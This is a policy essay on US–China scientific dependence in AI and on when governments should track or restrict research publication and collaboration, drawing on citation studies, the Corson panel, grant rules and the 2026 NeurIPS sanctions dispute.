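Scientific dependence between the United States and China has become less one-sided. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with the same phrases in earlier papers from around the world. In 2000, American papers accounted for 32 percent of the matches and Chinese papers for 1 percent. By 2025, the American share had fallen to 17 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 26 percent. China now leads in most of the critical technologies they examined, including AI.

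A shared phrase doesn't show that an inventor read the paper, and a country that publishes more papers will match more phrases. Chen and Esposito therefore also looked for the country where each phrase first appeared. Among phrases more than ten years old when the patent was filed, 41 percent came from the United States and 3 percent from China. Among newer phrases, 12 percent came from the United States and 46 percent from China. The older American ideas still matter, but a new restriction can't cut off access to them. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese researchers still cite American work far more readily than American researchers cite Chinese work, so the United States has probably lost much, but not all, of its leverage over Chinese science.

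The table applies the test to four cases. The replacement times are rough judgements.

| Dependence | Concentration | Who could cut it | Time to replace | Does the supplier need the user? | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's copy of Kimi K2.5 | One supplier | Nobody | Not urgent, as the copy keeps working | Irrelevant to the copy | Low |
| A French company's use of a closed American model | A few companies under one government | The developer or Washington | Hours with a tested substitute, perhaps months without | The developer does, Washington much less | High without a substitute |
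| A university's supply of new web text | Mostly Common Crawl | Common Crawl, or websites that block it | Months, if it can afford a crawler | Very little | Moderate |
| An American laboratory's recruitment from China | One country educates about half the field | Either government, or the researchers | Years | Less than it once did | High |

In all four cases, the supply can be identified. Published research is harder to judge because an idea may pass through several countries before anyone uses it, and it may also be able to reach its users by another route.

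### Removing a link from a citation network

Suppose that a German paper, B, cites an American paper, A. Another American paper, C, cites B, and an American patent cites C. A longer route connects A to a different American patent through three American papers, D, E and F.

| | Shortest route | Citations | American papers in between | Foreign papers in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A → B (Germany) → C → first patent | 3 | 1 | 1 |
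| After removing the link from A to B | A → D → E → F → second patent | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The idea still reaches an American patent, but by a longer route, and American laboratories have to do all the work in between. If D did not exist, the idea would never reach a patent. A broken link can also benefit the United States. If the nearest patent had been German, the detour would have given America an invention that would otherwise have gone to Germany.

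Esposito (2026), in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, carried out this exercise for 499,763 papers that had at least ten citations each and funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency. Esposito followed the citations forward from each paper to the nearest patent, counting only inventions with patent applications in the United States, Europe and Japan. Of the starting papers, 360,419 led to a patent. The typical route had three citations and took about eight years.

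Each paper counted towards the country of its last author, and each patent towards the country of one randomly chosen inventor. Americans wrote 83.1 percent of the starting papers and produced 61.5 percent of the patents, but 56.2 percent of the papers in between came from other countries. Foreign researchers therefore build on much of the research that American taxpayers fund before it leads to an American invention.

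Esposito then removed a random share of the citations that crossed the US border, raising the share from 10 to 100 percent, and each time found the shortest paths that remained. A country "captures" a path if the patent at the end belongs to one of its inventors. Productivity is the number of paths the United States captures divided by the number of American papers in the middle of those paths.

| Border-crossing citations removed | Paths captured by the US | Paths captured elsewhere | US productivity |
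|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Slight rise | Fall | Slight fall |
| 50 percent | −11 percent | −7 percent | −9 percent |
| 100 percent | −16 percent | −64 percent | −50 percent |

The small rise at 10 percent comes from rerouted paths that end in the United States. At 50 percent, the United States loses proportionally more than everyone else because the paths it captures cross its border more often, 0.48 times on average compared with 0.40. When every link is removed, other countries lose far more because research that starts in the United States can no longer reach them. Israel, for example, captures 83 percent fewer paths. In AI, US productivity falls by more than half.

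Esposito also estimated the effect on research that had not yet led to a patent. When the patent data end in 2021, 194,452 of the NSF-funded papers were in this group, and past experience suggested that about 100,900 of them would eventually reach a patent. With the border completely closed, the number captured by the United States would fall from 61,407 to 39,118, or by 36 percent, although the paper gives 39. Esposito estimates that about $6.7 billion of NSF spending supported the research the United States would no longer capture. Not all of that money would be wasted, because some of the research would reach patents abroad and research can be useful without leading to a patent.

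### How far to trust the simulation

Most of the 50 percent fall in productivity follows from the way Esposito defines it. Let *u* be the American share of the papers in the middle of the paths that the United States captures, and *m* the number of such papers per path. Productivity is then

$$\Pi=\frac{1}{u\,m}$$

At present *u* is 54.7 percent, and without any foreign links it must be 100 percent. If *m* stayed the same, productivity would fall by 45 percent, to 0.547 of its present level, even though the same amount of research led to each patent. Esposito names this shift to domestic research as one of two causes of the fall in productivity, along with longer paths. The shift is a real cost, because Americans would have to pay for research that foreigners now do, but it doesn't mean that turning science into inventions would become twice as hard. The 16 percent fall in captured paths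 is a better guide to that difficulty, since it doesn't depend on who wrote the papers in the middle.

Citations are also an imperfect proxy for the movement of ideas, and the shortest citation chain may not be the one that mattered. The simulation probably overestimates the damage because it keeps every existing paper and patent as it is, whereas real scientists who lost one source would look for another or do the missing work themselves. But a restriction that kept researchers apart would also stop them from passing on tacit knowledge and prevent some papers from being written, and the simulation leaves out those losses.

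Deleting citations at random doesn't resemble any likely policy. The US government is much more likely to restrict work with China than with Canada, but the simulation treats citations to either country the same. Of the paths that end outside the United States, 45,919 end in Europe and 9,954 in China, so a large part of the measured harm may come from cutting off allies. An official considering limits on China would learn much more from rerunning the simulation with only US-Chinese citations removed.

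Patents are a poor stand-in for frontier AI models. A study of patents would have missed the training algorithm Muon, for example. The data also end before ChatGPT appeared. Because every path begins with NSF-funded research, the study can't show how much American AI relies on ideas that began abroad.

Esposito gives good evidence that American invention draws heavily on foreign research in the middle stages. The size of the loss from any actual restriction is much less certain, and the simulation can't show how large it would be for AI.

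### Looking for chokepoints among AI organisations

Cen and colleagues mapped organisations instead of papers. They began with 36 developers of large AI models and ran monthly Google searches for news of each one's deals and partnerships since November 2022. They used an AI model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom from more than 13,000 of the resulting documents. The map contains about 9,700 organisations and other actors, or 4,520 after the researchers removed those that seldom appeared. When they checked 50 of the relationships by hand, 45 were right, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available.

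Google has the most links (1,345), followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The number of links doesn't show who supplies whom, so the researchers also calculated a score that places suppliers above their customers. The chip manufacturer TSMC ranks first. Among organisations that supply models, Together AI, Amazon and Nvidia rank highest, while the US military and Apple are near the bottom. Amazon and Together AI rank high partly because they sell access to models that other companies developed, and a customer who checks only the developer could overlook them.

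To find possible chokepoints, Cen and colleagues used a program to sort the network into groups whose members have many links to each other, then counted each organisation's links to other groups. Google has 574 and OpenAI 496. OpenAI has the most for models alone, with 213, and Google has the most for data, with 67. These companies would cause widespread disruption if they failed. It is less clear whether they are chokepoints, because more than half of all links in the network run between groups, so many customers may have another route. A stronger test would be to remove each company from the network and count how many organisations lose their only supplier, much as Esposito did with citations.

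The map's Herfindahl figures need similar care. They are 0.054 for computing hardware, 0.036 for models and 0.026 for data, all far below the agencies' threshold of 0.18. But they are based on shares of reported relationships, so a small trial can count as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration is rising, partly because the reciprocal of the index has risen, but a rising reciprocal indicates more equal shares. Two other measures do support their conclusion.

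Private deals are the biggest gap in this method. The searches were in English and skipped pages behind paywalls, and about 80 percent of the relationships in the filtered map appear in only one document, so many others probably appear in none. Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 shows how easily the method can miss a dependence. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, is not one of the 36 starting companies, and a search of public documents would have found nothing until users spotted the references to Kimi. An official who needs to know about such a dependence before it breaks will have to ask the companies.

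## How to decide what to track and what to restrict

A government can track knowledge by recording where it comes from, who pays for it and who works with whom, for example by asking companies which foreign models and data they use. It can also restrict the flow by holding back a paper, closing a project to some nationalities or refusing to share a dataset. The two measures need separate arguments, because a good reason to know about a collaboration may not be enough to justify ending it.

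Much of the current debate about restriction concerns algorithmic secrets, the unpublished know-how used to design and train models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that such a secret may be a single sentence, which a thief can copy from an internal message and a researcher can carry to a new employer.

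### Strengthening a rival's military

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and could field a new capability within weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, can find software flaws and combine them into an attack on its own. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone in the United States had one. The argument applies to far more than weapons research, because any method that improves a general model may also improve its military uses.

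Methods are valuable to a rival because they let it do more with the chips it has. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A thief can use a stolen method in every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them only one model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks the danger is growing as AI systems begin to speed up their own development.

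The usual objection to restricting research is that rivals will rediscover the results. A National Academies panel led by the physicist Dale Corson considered this in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), which examined whether American universities were helping the Soviet military. Its example was the atomic bomb. Dropping the bomb proved that one could be built, and the radiation revealed its basic character, so trained scientists could guess a good deal more even without spies. Building one was still hard, but other governments could start with confidence that it was possible.

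AI companies reveal even more, because they sell access to their inventions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders easily spotted the idea of "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no trace. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that researchers have reproduced AI breakthroughs from very little information. Withholding papers also closes only one route for a laboratory with few chips to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the output of the leaders' models.

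What to restrict depends partly on how much there is to protect. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* suggests that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less computing power and worse data. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, since developers of open-weight models could also keep up by stealing secrets or by distillation. Toner told the Senate that Chinese researchers are innovative and that public information doesn't show how much distillation has helped them.

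The military argument therefore depends heavily on how long a particular secret would last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this its "shelf life" and think it ranges from weeks to years.

### Helping criminals and terrorists

Criminals and terrorists seldom have research laboratories, so the argument that others will rediscover a restricted result anyway is weaker for them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when a publication helps attackers more than defenders. A publication helps an attacker only if they are skilled enough to use the result but not to have found it alone, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing only an idea mostly helps experts, while publishing code helps less skilled people and publishing trained weights helps people who can't afford to train a model.

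Publishing research helps defenders if it leads them to a fix they can distribute easily. In computer security it often does, because a company can write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are harder to change. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They deliberately left out the other benefits of research, such as medicine and economic growth, so a net harm to security isn't enough to justify a ban.

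When OpenAI delayed the release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding back part of the research was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some states may be able to do such research themselves, but point out that many other potential wrongdoers have less access to AI talent and computing power. They also reject the excuse that somebody else would have published anyway, and tell researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. A government can't impose its rule on foreign researchers, though, so it still has to consider what they would publish.

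Open-weight models have strengthened part of this argument since 2020. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that techniques for improving a finished model are cheap enough for small teams, or even individuals, to apply to a downloaded model. The Goldilocks zone for those techniques now includes people who could never have trained a large model.

Openness also lets outsiders find flaws. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) observes that computer security became more transparent despite companies' warnings about trade secrets, and that this doesn't seem to have crippled the industry. This precedent is a good argument for letting outsiders examine AI systems already in public use, but a weaker one for publishing a new attack method that has no fix.

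### Keeping a lead for safety

A country may also want a lead so that its developers have time to be careful. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), imagined a team that has built an extremely capable AI and needs six more months to make it controllable. If the team is a year ahead, it can take the six months. If everyone has the same algorithms and the nearest competitor is only weeks behind, it would lose the lead by stopping, perhaps to somebody less careful. For the same reason, developers in a close race are less willing to accept safety measures that make a system slower.

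Anthropic uses a similar argument to recommend that democracies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It expects that a close race would push companies to release models early and make governments reluctant to regulate. An earlier essay, *Lock Down the Labs* from *Situational Awareness*, warned that all of America's investment would be wasted if China could steal the weights or the key breakthroughs.

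But a lead only gives a company the option of being cautious. The company could equally use the extra months to make its model more powerful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones. Its argument may still be right, but an official should look for independent evidence that leading companies do slow down when they can.

Bostrom did not recommend general secrecy. He thought that openness would make one small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, and that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in both the short and long run. Toner has since listed things companies could disclose without helping competitors much: test results, the goals they train models to follow, their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and how far AI is automating their research. A government could therefore protect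 training methods and still require companies to report dangers.

Bostrom expected shared algorithms to leave computing power and data as the main differences between developers. If Anthropic is right that the United States has far more computing power than China, openness would leave America's largest advantage in place. Methods that save computing power are the exception, because they are most useful to developers with the fewest chips.

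### One-sided access and a supplier's leverage

Openness can benefit a country even when its rival learns more from the exchange. In 1982 more scientific information flowed to the Soviet Union than came back, but the National Academies panel found that contact still gave Americans access to Soviet science in many key areas. China today publishes much more than the Soviet Union did, and an American company, Cursor, built its product on a Chinese model. Anthropic believes that Chinese laboratories are now starting to keep their best models private. If they also stopped publishing their methods, the objection that openness is one-sided would be much stronger.

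Cutting contact would also leave Americans knowing less about Chinese research. Cole Donovan, who worked on research security at the White House, argues in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026) that intelligence officers rarely have the training to pass as specialists in a university laboratory, so the government relies on scientists' ordinary conversations to avoid surprises.

American policy accepted the risks of openness when the country had an overwhelming lead. The National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) reports that Patrick Gallagher of the University of Pittsburgh asked how a smaller lead changes the calculation, and said that nobody had answered yet. A smaller lead makes each leak more serious, but it also means Americans have more to learn from other countries.

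A hostile supplier's leverage is a different problem. The US can reduce it by keeping a stored copy or a tested substitute, but not by keeping American research secret. Broad bans can even give an adversary more leverage. Donovan warns that the proposed SAFE Research Act could force scientists with US government funding to leave a large international project whenever researchers linked to an adversary joined it. China could then push Americans out of a project by sending people to it.

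### What secrecy costs at home

The Corson panel contrasted "security through secrecy" with "security by accomplishment", which means staying ahead by inventing faster. Its best example was the transistor. Information about transistors circulated freely in the early 1950s, which helped American electronics and computer companies take a commanding lead. The panel reasoned that a country can safely let its rivals read its papers if it turns discoveries into products faster than they do.

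Secrecy can slow work even inside a single project. Donovan retells the physicist Richard Feynman's account of the Manhattan Project, in which staff separating uranium at Oak Ridge did not know enough nuclear physics to solve their own problems. After Feynman and others persuaded officials to share what Los Alamos knew, production recovered and the risk of a serious accident fell.

AI companies would face the same difficulty, because the main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is dividing knowledge into compartments. Drawing on the judgement of 20 experts, they describe five levels of protection. The first two are largely good security habits, such as encrypting devices and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The fifth is meant to resist the most capable states. It forbids remote work on the protected methods, restricts travel, bars anyone from working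 in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and may require staff to live on site. The experts mostly agreed about the drawbacks of strict security but disagreed about whether it was worth them.

The JASON group of scientific advisers estimated that controlled buildings and security staff could add $1 million to $3 million a year to a university research programme that already cost that much. The estimate draws on the experience of one university, Oklahoma, so it is a rough guide to the scale of the cost, not a reliable average.

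Restrictions may also drive researchers away. Bostrom noted that ambitious young researchers want to publish because it proves their ability to future employers. In the 1950s the United States detained and then deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on suspicion of communist sympathies, and he went on to build China's missile programme. His case shows how serious a single mistake can be, though not how common such cases are. Donovan adds that when an agency refuses a grant on security grounds, the applicant keeps the idea and has a reason to take it abroad.

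### What evidence would favour each side

| Question | Evidence for restriction | Evidence for openness |
|---|---|---|
| Does publication help a rival's military? | Investigators trace a military system to a method the rival lacked | The rival already had an equivalent method |
| Does it help criminals? | Attackers use released code and no remedy exists | Defenders use the release to fix flaws before attackers exploit them |
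| Does a lead improve safety? | Developers that are far ahead delay risky models | Developers release just as fast when they are far ahead |
| Is access one-sided? | Rivals use American work and stop publishing their own | American companies keep adopting rivals' methods |
| Is secrecy cheap at home? | Researchers stay and domestic firms keep pace | Researchers leave or domestic firms fall behind |

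The Corson panel looked for evidence on the first question and found serious losses of technology to the Soviet Union, but nobody showed it a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a loss critical to national security. Equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade had done more damage. Donovan writes that there are still few public examples of harm from sharing government-funded basic research. The shortage of public examples counts against broad controls, but less than it may seem, because a government might keep the best examples secret and a rival would have no reason to reveal them.

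### A secret that lasts four months

Suppose an American firm invents a training method that speeds up its progress by 25 percent (all figures here are hypothetical). If the firm publishes the method, other American firms start using it after one month and a Chinese rival after two. If the firm keeps it secret, everyone else rediscovers it after four months.

A firm's lead over the rival changes by

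$$\Delta L = 0.25\,(t_{\text{rival}} - t_{\text{firm}})$$

where each *t* is the month in which that developer starts using the method. For the inventor, *t* is zero. The table gives the change in months of progress.

| | Inventor's lead over the rival | Each other American firm's lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Published | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Secret for four months | +1 | 0 |
| Secret, but the rival steals it after one month | +0.25 | −0.75 |

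Secrecy doubles the inventor's gain. It also extends the inventor's lead over its American competitors by a month, compared with a quarter of a month under publication. A company therefore has a good commercial reason to keep the method secret, whatever the effect on the country.

Whether secrecy or publication does more for the country's lead depends on who made the discovery. If the most advanced American laboratory made it, secrecy adds a month to the national lead and publication adds half a month. If a small firm made it, the most advanced laboratory gains nothing when the discovery is kept secret but would gain a quarter of a month by reading the paper.

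Theft is the worst outcome, because the rival then has the method while law-abiding American firms do not. It is also a realistic danger, since Toner told the Senate that in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted information about how the company develops its technology. Before a government asks firms to keep methods secret, it should check that they can protect them from theft.

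The result depends on the assumption that American firms put a published method to use sooner than the Chinese rival. The Corson panel thought American industry absorbed new technology faster than Soviet industry did. It may not do so faster than Chinese industry, since Moonshot took Muon from a public web page and got it working on a trillion-parameter model. If firms in both countries needed one month to adopt a method, publication would add nothing to the other American firms' lead and only a quarter of a month to the inventor's. Secrecy would then look considerably better.

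The example also leaves out the effect on future research. Firms may invest less if they can't profit from their discoveries, but openness saves them from duplicating each other's work. Bostrom could not tell which effect would be larger if a general rule pushed every developer towards openness.

### The Corson criteria

The Corson panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of its criteria. Two hypothetical projects illustrate the criteria. In one, a university team finds a way to train language models with 10 percent less computing. In the other, a university team records how warheads and decoys appear on an American missile-defence radar, and labels the recordings so that a model can learn to tell them apart.

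| Criterion | Training method | Radar dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The field is moving fast, and results soon reach use | Yes | Yes |
| It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques | Arguably, since a training recipe resembles a production technique | Yes |
| It would give the rival a significant military advantage soon | Unlikely | Yes, as the rival could design better decoys |
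| The United States is the only source, or other sources are friendly and equally secure | No, as Chinese laboratories publish comparable methods | Yes, if no one else has recordings of that radar |
| Result | Leave open | Restrict |

The panel wanted the government to consider classifying research that would clearly lead to military products in a short time. For sensitive work that did not meet this standard, it set limits on what the government could require in a research agreement. The government could keep citizens of named countries off the project, but not out of classrooms or buildings. It could also have 60 days to request changes to a paper, but could not order them. The panel opposed making universities monitor foreigners, and wanted the government to keep a count of the restrictions it imposed.

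The fourth criterion will probably exempt most AI methods, because several countries now do leading research. A method that cut the computing needed tenfold and that nobody else had might meet all four criteria, but only until someone rediscovered it. Any restriction should therefore have an expiry date. In 1982, business leaders similarly asked the panel that controls end promptly once the American monopoly ended.

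Two of the panel's assumptions need updating. It described Soviet weapons designers as conservative and cut off from academic science, so new research reached them slowly. If Anthropic's account of the Chinese military is accurate, the third criterion is easier to meet today. The panel also concentrated on government-funded university research, while companies now build almost all leading models. The criteria concern a rival state, so research that could help terrorists also needs Shevlane and Dafoe's test.

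Recent writers disagree about how much to restrict beyond such narrow cases. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that governments and developers may have to limit the publication of high-risk algorithmic secrets, and that protecting these secrets is probably more neglected than protecting weights. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* would restrict information only in extremely narrow and dangerous domains, because controls on ideas are hard to enforce and easy to abuse. Both positions would allow a government to protect the radar data. They could disagree about a powerful general method, where the case for secrecy depends on how long the secret would last and how many domestic firms would go without it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods deserve protection.

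### Whether to track people and funding

Tracking leaves papers and people free to move, and without it officials may not notice a vulnerable dependence until it fails. Nextgov's *China's AI surge exposes America's blind spot* argues that US agencies often don't know whom they are funding, what foreign affiliations those researchers have, or how much American AI relies on foreign models. It recommends mapping research networks as carefully as the military maps its suppliers. Some researchers have concealed ties to a foreign military while taking US government money, and Donovan, who criticises much of the current system, agrees that the government should not reward concealment.

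The Nextgov article is by Jürgen Wastl, a vice-president of Digital Science, and draws on a report by the company's chief executive. Digital Science sells research databases and analysis, so it would benefit if agencies took the advice. The article discloses Wastl's job and may still be right, but it warns that joint research can be a channel for theft and foreign influence without citing a case. An agency should ask for such cases and for an independent test of the product's error rate. Universities have the opposite interest, since they receive the grants and pay for much of the compliance.

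Error rates matter because concealed military ties are presumably rare. Suppose that 10,000 researchers apply for grants and 20 of them are hiding such ties. A screening program that catches 90 percent of the 20 and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else would produce 18 correct matches and about 200 false ones. Only about one in 12 flagged researchers would be hiding military ties. If the program matches names, it would also wrongly flag Chinese researchers more often than most others, because many Chinese names look identical in the Roman alphabet.

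A false match can end a career if officials treat it as proof. Donovan reports that 119 scientists, almost half of those the National Institutes of Health investigated over foreign interference, lost their jobs because of undisclosed affiliations, patents or grants. Those figures don't show how many had passed anything sensitive to a foreign government. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions, in 2022. Matt Olsen, then an assistant attorney general, said grouping the cases under that name had helped create a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

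Fear of such investigations can deter researchers who have done nothing wrong. Donovan expects universities that are unsure of the rules to exclude people of some ethnicities, even from work that has little to do with security. Tracking can then have the same effect as a restriction, without anyone having had to justify one.

The danger is much smaller when an agency tracks institutions, datasets and models instead of individuals. Most supply-chain questions, such as which base model a company uses, can be answered without personal files. Checks on individuals are easier to defend for projects that meet the Corson criteria, or for staff with access to a company's most sensitive secrets. Toner wants companies to be able to vet and monitor those staff closely, but with "a scalpel" rather than "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures".

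## Restricting publication and joint research

Companies and universities do most AI research, and US policy has deliberately left unclassified science open since 1985. A government that wants to keep a result from a rival or end a collaboration therefore has only a few imperfect tools, which the table lists roughly in order of reach.

| Tool | Who decides | What it covers | How it usually fails |
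|---|---|---|---|
| Company secrecy | The developer | Its own methods, data and test results | Rivals rediscover the method, and outsiders can't check the company's claims |
| Review before publication | An employer, funder, journal or conference | One paper at a time | The paper is already online, or its dangers are not obvious |
| Grant conditions | A funding agency or legislature | Research that public money supports | Researchers give up lawful work to be safe |
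| Sanctions | In the US, the Treasury | Dealings with named people and organisations | Institutions apply them to people they don't cover |
| Export control | In the US, mainly the Commerce Department | Unpublished technology and software | Publication takes the information out of control |
| Classification | Government agencies | Information the government owns or controls | Most private research is out of reach |

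### Company secrecy

Companies can keep their methods secret without anyone's permission. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

Nobody outside the companies can measure exactly how much they withhold. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from revised questions and the addition of several secretive companies, so the scores are better evidence of how little companies disclose than of how fast their disclosure is declining.

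Secrecy also affects safety research. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data that Anthropic had provided. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

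That reason is plausible, since evidence about what speeds up research could help a competitor decide where to invest. The redactions also suit Anthropic commercially, and a reader of the public version can't tell which consideration led to a particular redaction. Letting an outside evaluator see the full evidence partly addresses this problem. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which would have been very hard to establish from public documents.

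### Review before publication

Conferences and journals can refuse dangerous work. The NeurIPS (2026) author handbook rules out research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Under the handbook, authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, and those who release a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards.

These rules catch papers with an obvious purpose, but a general training method would pass even if an army could use it. The same handbook lets authors post their papers online before review is finished, so a rejected paper may already be public.

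Stronger review has been tried in biology. In late 2011 a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to remove the methods from two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Vaccine researchers and health officials had good reason to see those methods, but there was no workable system for sharing them only with people who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after the researchers revised the papers, and both journals published them in full. A government would need such a system before asking for redactions to AI papers.

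### Conditions on public grants

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, three years after the Corson panel recommended leaving most university research open. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must classify it. Otherwise, the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work unless a statute provides for it.

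The exception for statutes matters because NSDD-189 is a president's instruction to the executive branch and doesn't bind Congress. Another president could replace it, but George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed it in 2001.

Congress has attached conditions to research funding. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending funds on bilateral work with China without special approval. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 makes scientists ineligible for federal research awards if they belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme, which broadly means one that pays researchers to transfer knowledge improperly or hide their commitments.

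The Wolf Amendment shows how easily an institution can apply a restriction too broadly. In 2013 NASA's Ames Research Center barred Chinese nationals from a conference on planets around other stars, and several American astronomers boycotted it. Representative Frank Wolf, the law's sponsor, pointed out that the amendment covered bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and didn't bar individuals from such a meeting. NASA then reversed its decision.

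The proposed SAFE Research Act would go much further. It would deny federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with people affiliated with institutions in China or other "foreign adversary" countries. The House version counted joint papers from the previous five years among these collaborations. The House put the measure in its defence bill for fiscal year 2026, but negotiators left it out of the law that Congress passed in December 2025. It was still under consideration when Donovan, the former White House official, criticised it in 2026.

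Such a rule would be simple to enforce because co-authors' names are public. But it would treat a joint paper on crop disease like one on missile guidance, and a scientist could not undo a paper written when the collaboration was legal. Grant applicants with the most foreign co-authors, who tend to be established researchers, would have the most to lose. The strongest argument for the act is that agencies have often failed to identify risky partners one by one. A narrower bill could address this failure by naming particular military laboratories and subjects.

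### Sanctions and the NeurIPS dispute

Sanctions forbid dealings with named people and organisations, whatever the subject. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main US lists, while the Commerce Department keeps a separate one for exports. Much of the trouble at NeurIPS came from differences between these lists.

| List | Agency | What it forbids | Is Huawei on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
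| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) | Treasury | Almost all dealings, including services | No |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies | Treasury | Buying or selling the companies' securities | Yes |
| Entity List | Commerce | Sending them controlled goods, software or technology without a licence | Yes |

The NeurIPS Foundation is based in California, so it has to obey US sanctions rules even though the 2026 conference is in Sydney. In earlier years it excluded only Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), as the journalist Baptista reported. On 23 March 2026 it published a handbook that tied submissions to US sanctions and linked to the general search tool of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). That tool covers the SDN list and several others, including one that only restricts trading in securities. Anyone who followed the link would have concluded that researchers at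 Huawei or SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, could not submit papers.

The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional body, responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers and to withhold services such as reviewing, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Researchers outside China also objected. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, who had reviewed for the conference since 2020, declined to review this time. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore also refused to review and called the policy absurd, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

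On 27 March the organisers apologised. The explanation from NeurIPS (2026) is that the foundation and its lawyers had miscommunicated, and that nobody had intended to go beyond the law. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes SDNs and anyone the foundation reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. (The page places OFAC in the State Department. It belongs to the Treasury.)

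Press accounts also confused the lists. A timeline that Caixin Global labelled as AI-generated put Huawei and SenseTime on the SDN list, and Yicai Global (2026) wrote that the conference had excluded institutions on the "entity list". Either description would mislead readers about the correction. If Huawei had been an SDN, the conference's return to the SDN list would not have readmitted the company's researchers.

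The corrected rule still leaves open whether a conference may legally review, edit and publish work by a named SDN. NeurIPS counts these activities as services, which it may not provide to an SDN. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that had required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries, and journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) could continue to review and copy-edit work from Iran and Cuba. That decision concerned authors in embargoed countries, so it doesn't settle the question for SDNs. Yasser Roudi, of King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook could have said whether the organisers had asked OFAC for an exemption. Asking OFAC first would probably also have exposed the mistake in the original rule.

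### What China did after the apology

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential official body, announced its own measures on the day of the apology. It condemned NeurIPS for bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). It stopped accepting applications for funding to attend and said it would not recognise papers from the 2026 conference as representative work in applications for its projects.

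CAST kept this measure in place after NeurIPS corrected the rule, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Chinese researchers could still submit papers, and universities could still count them in promotion decisions. But researchers had to guess how a future committee would react, which gave them good reason to stay away. One Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair, a senior reviewing role, told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit in case officials judged it "politically incorrect".

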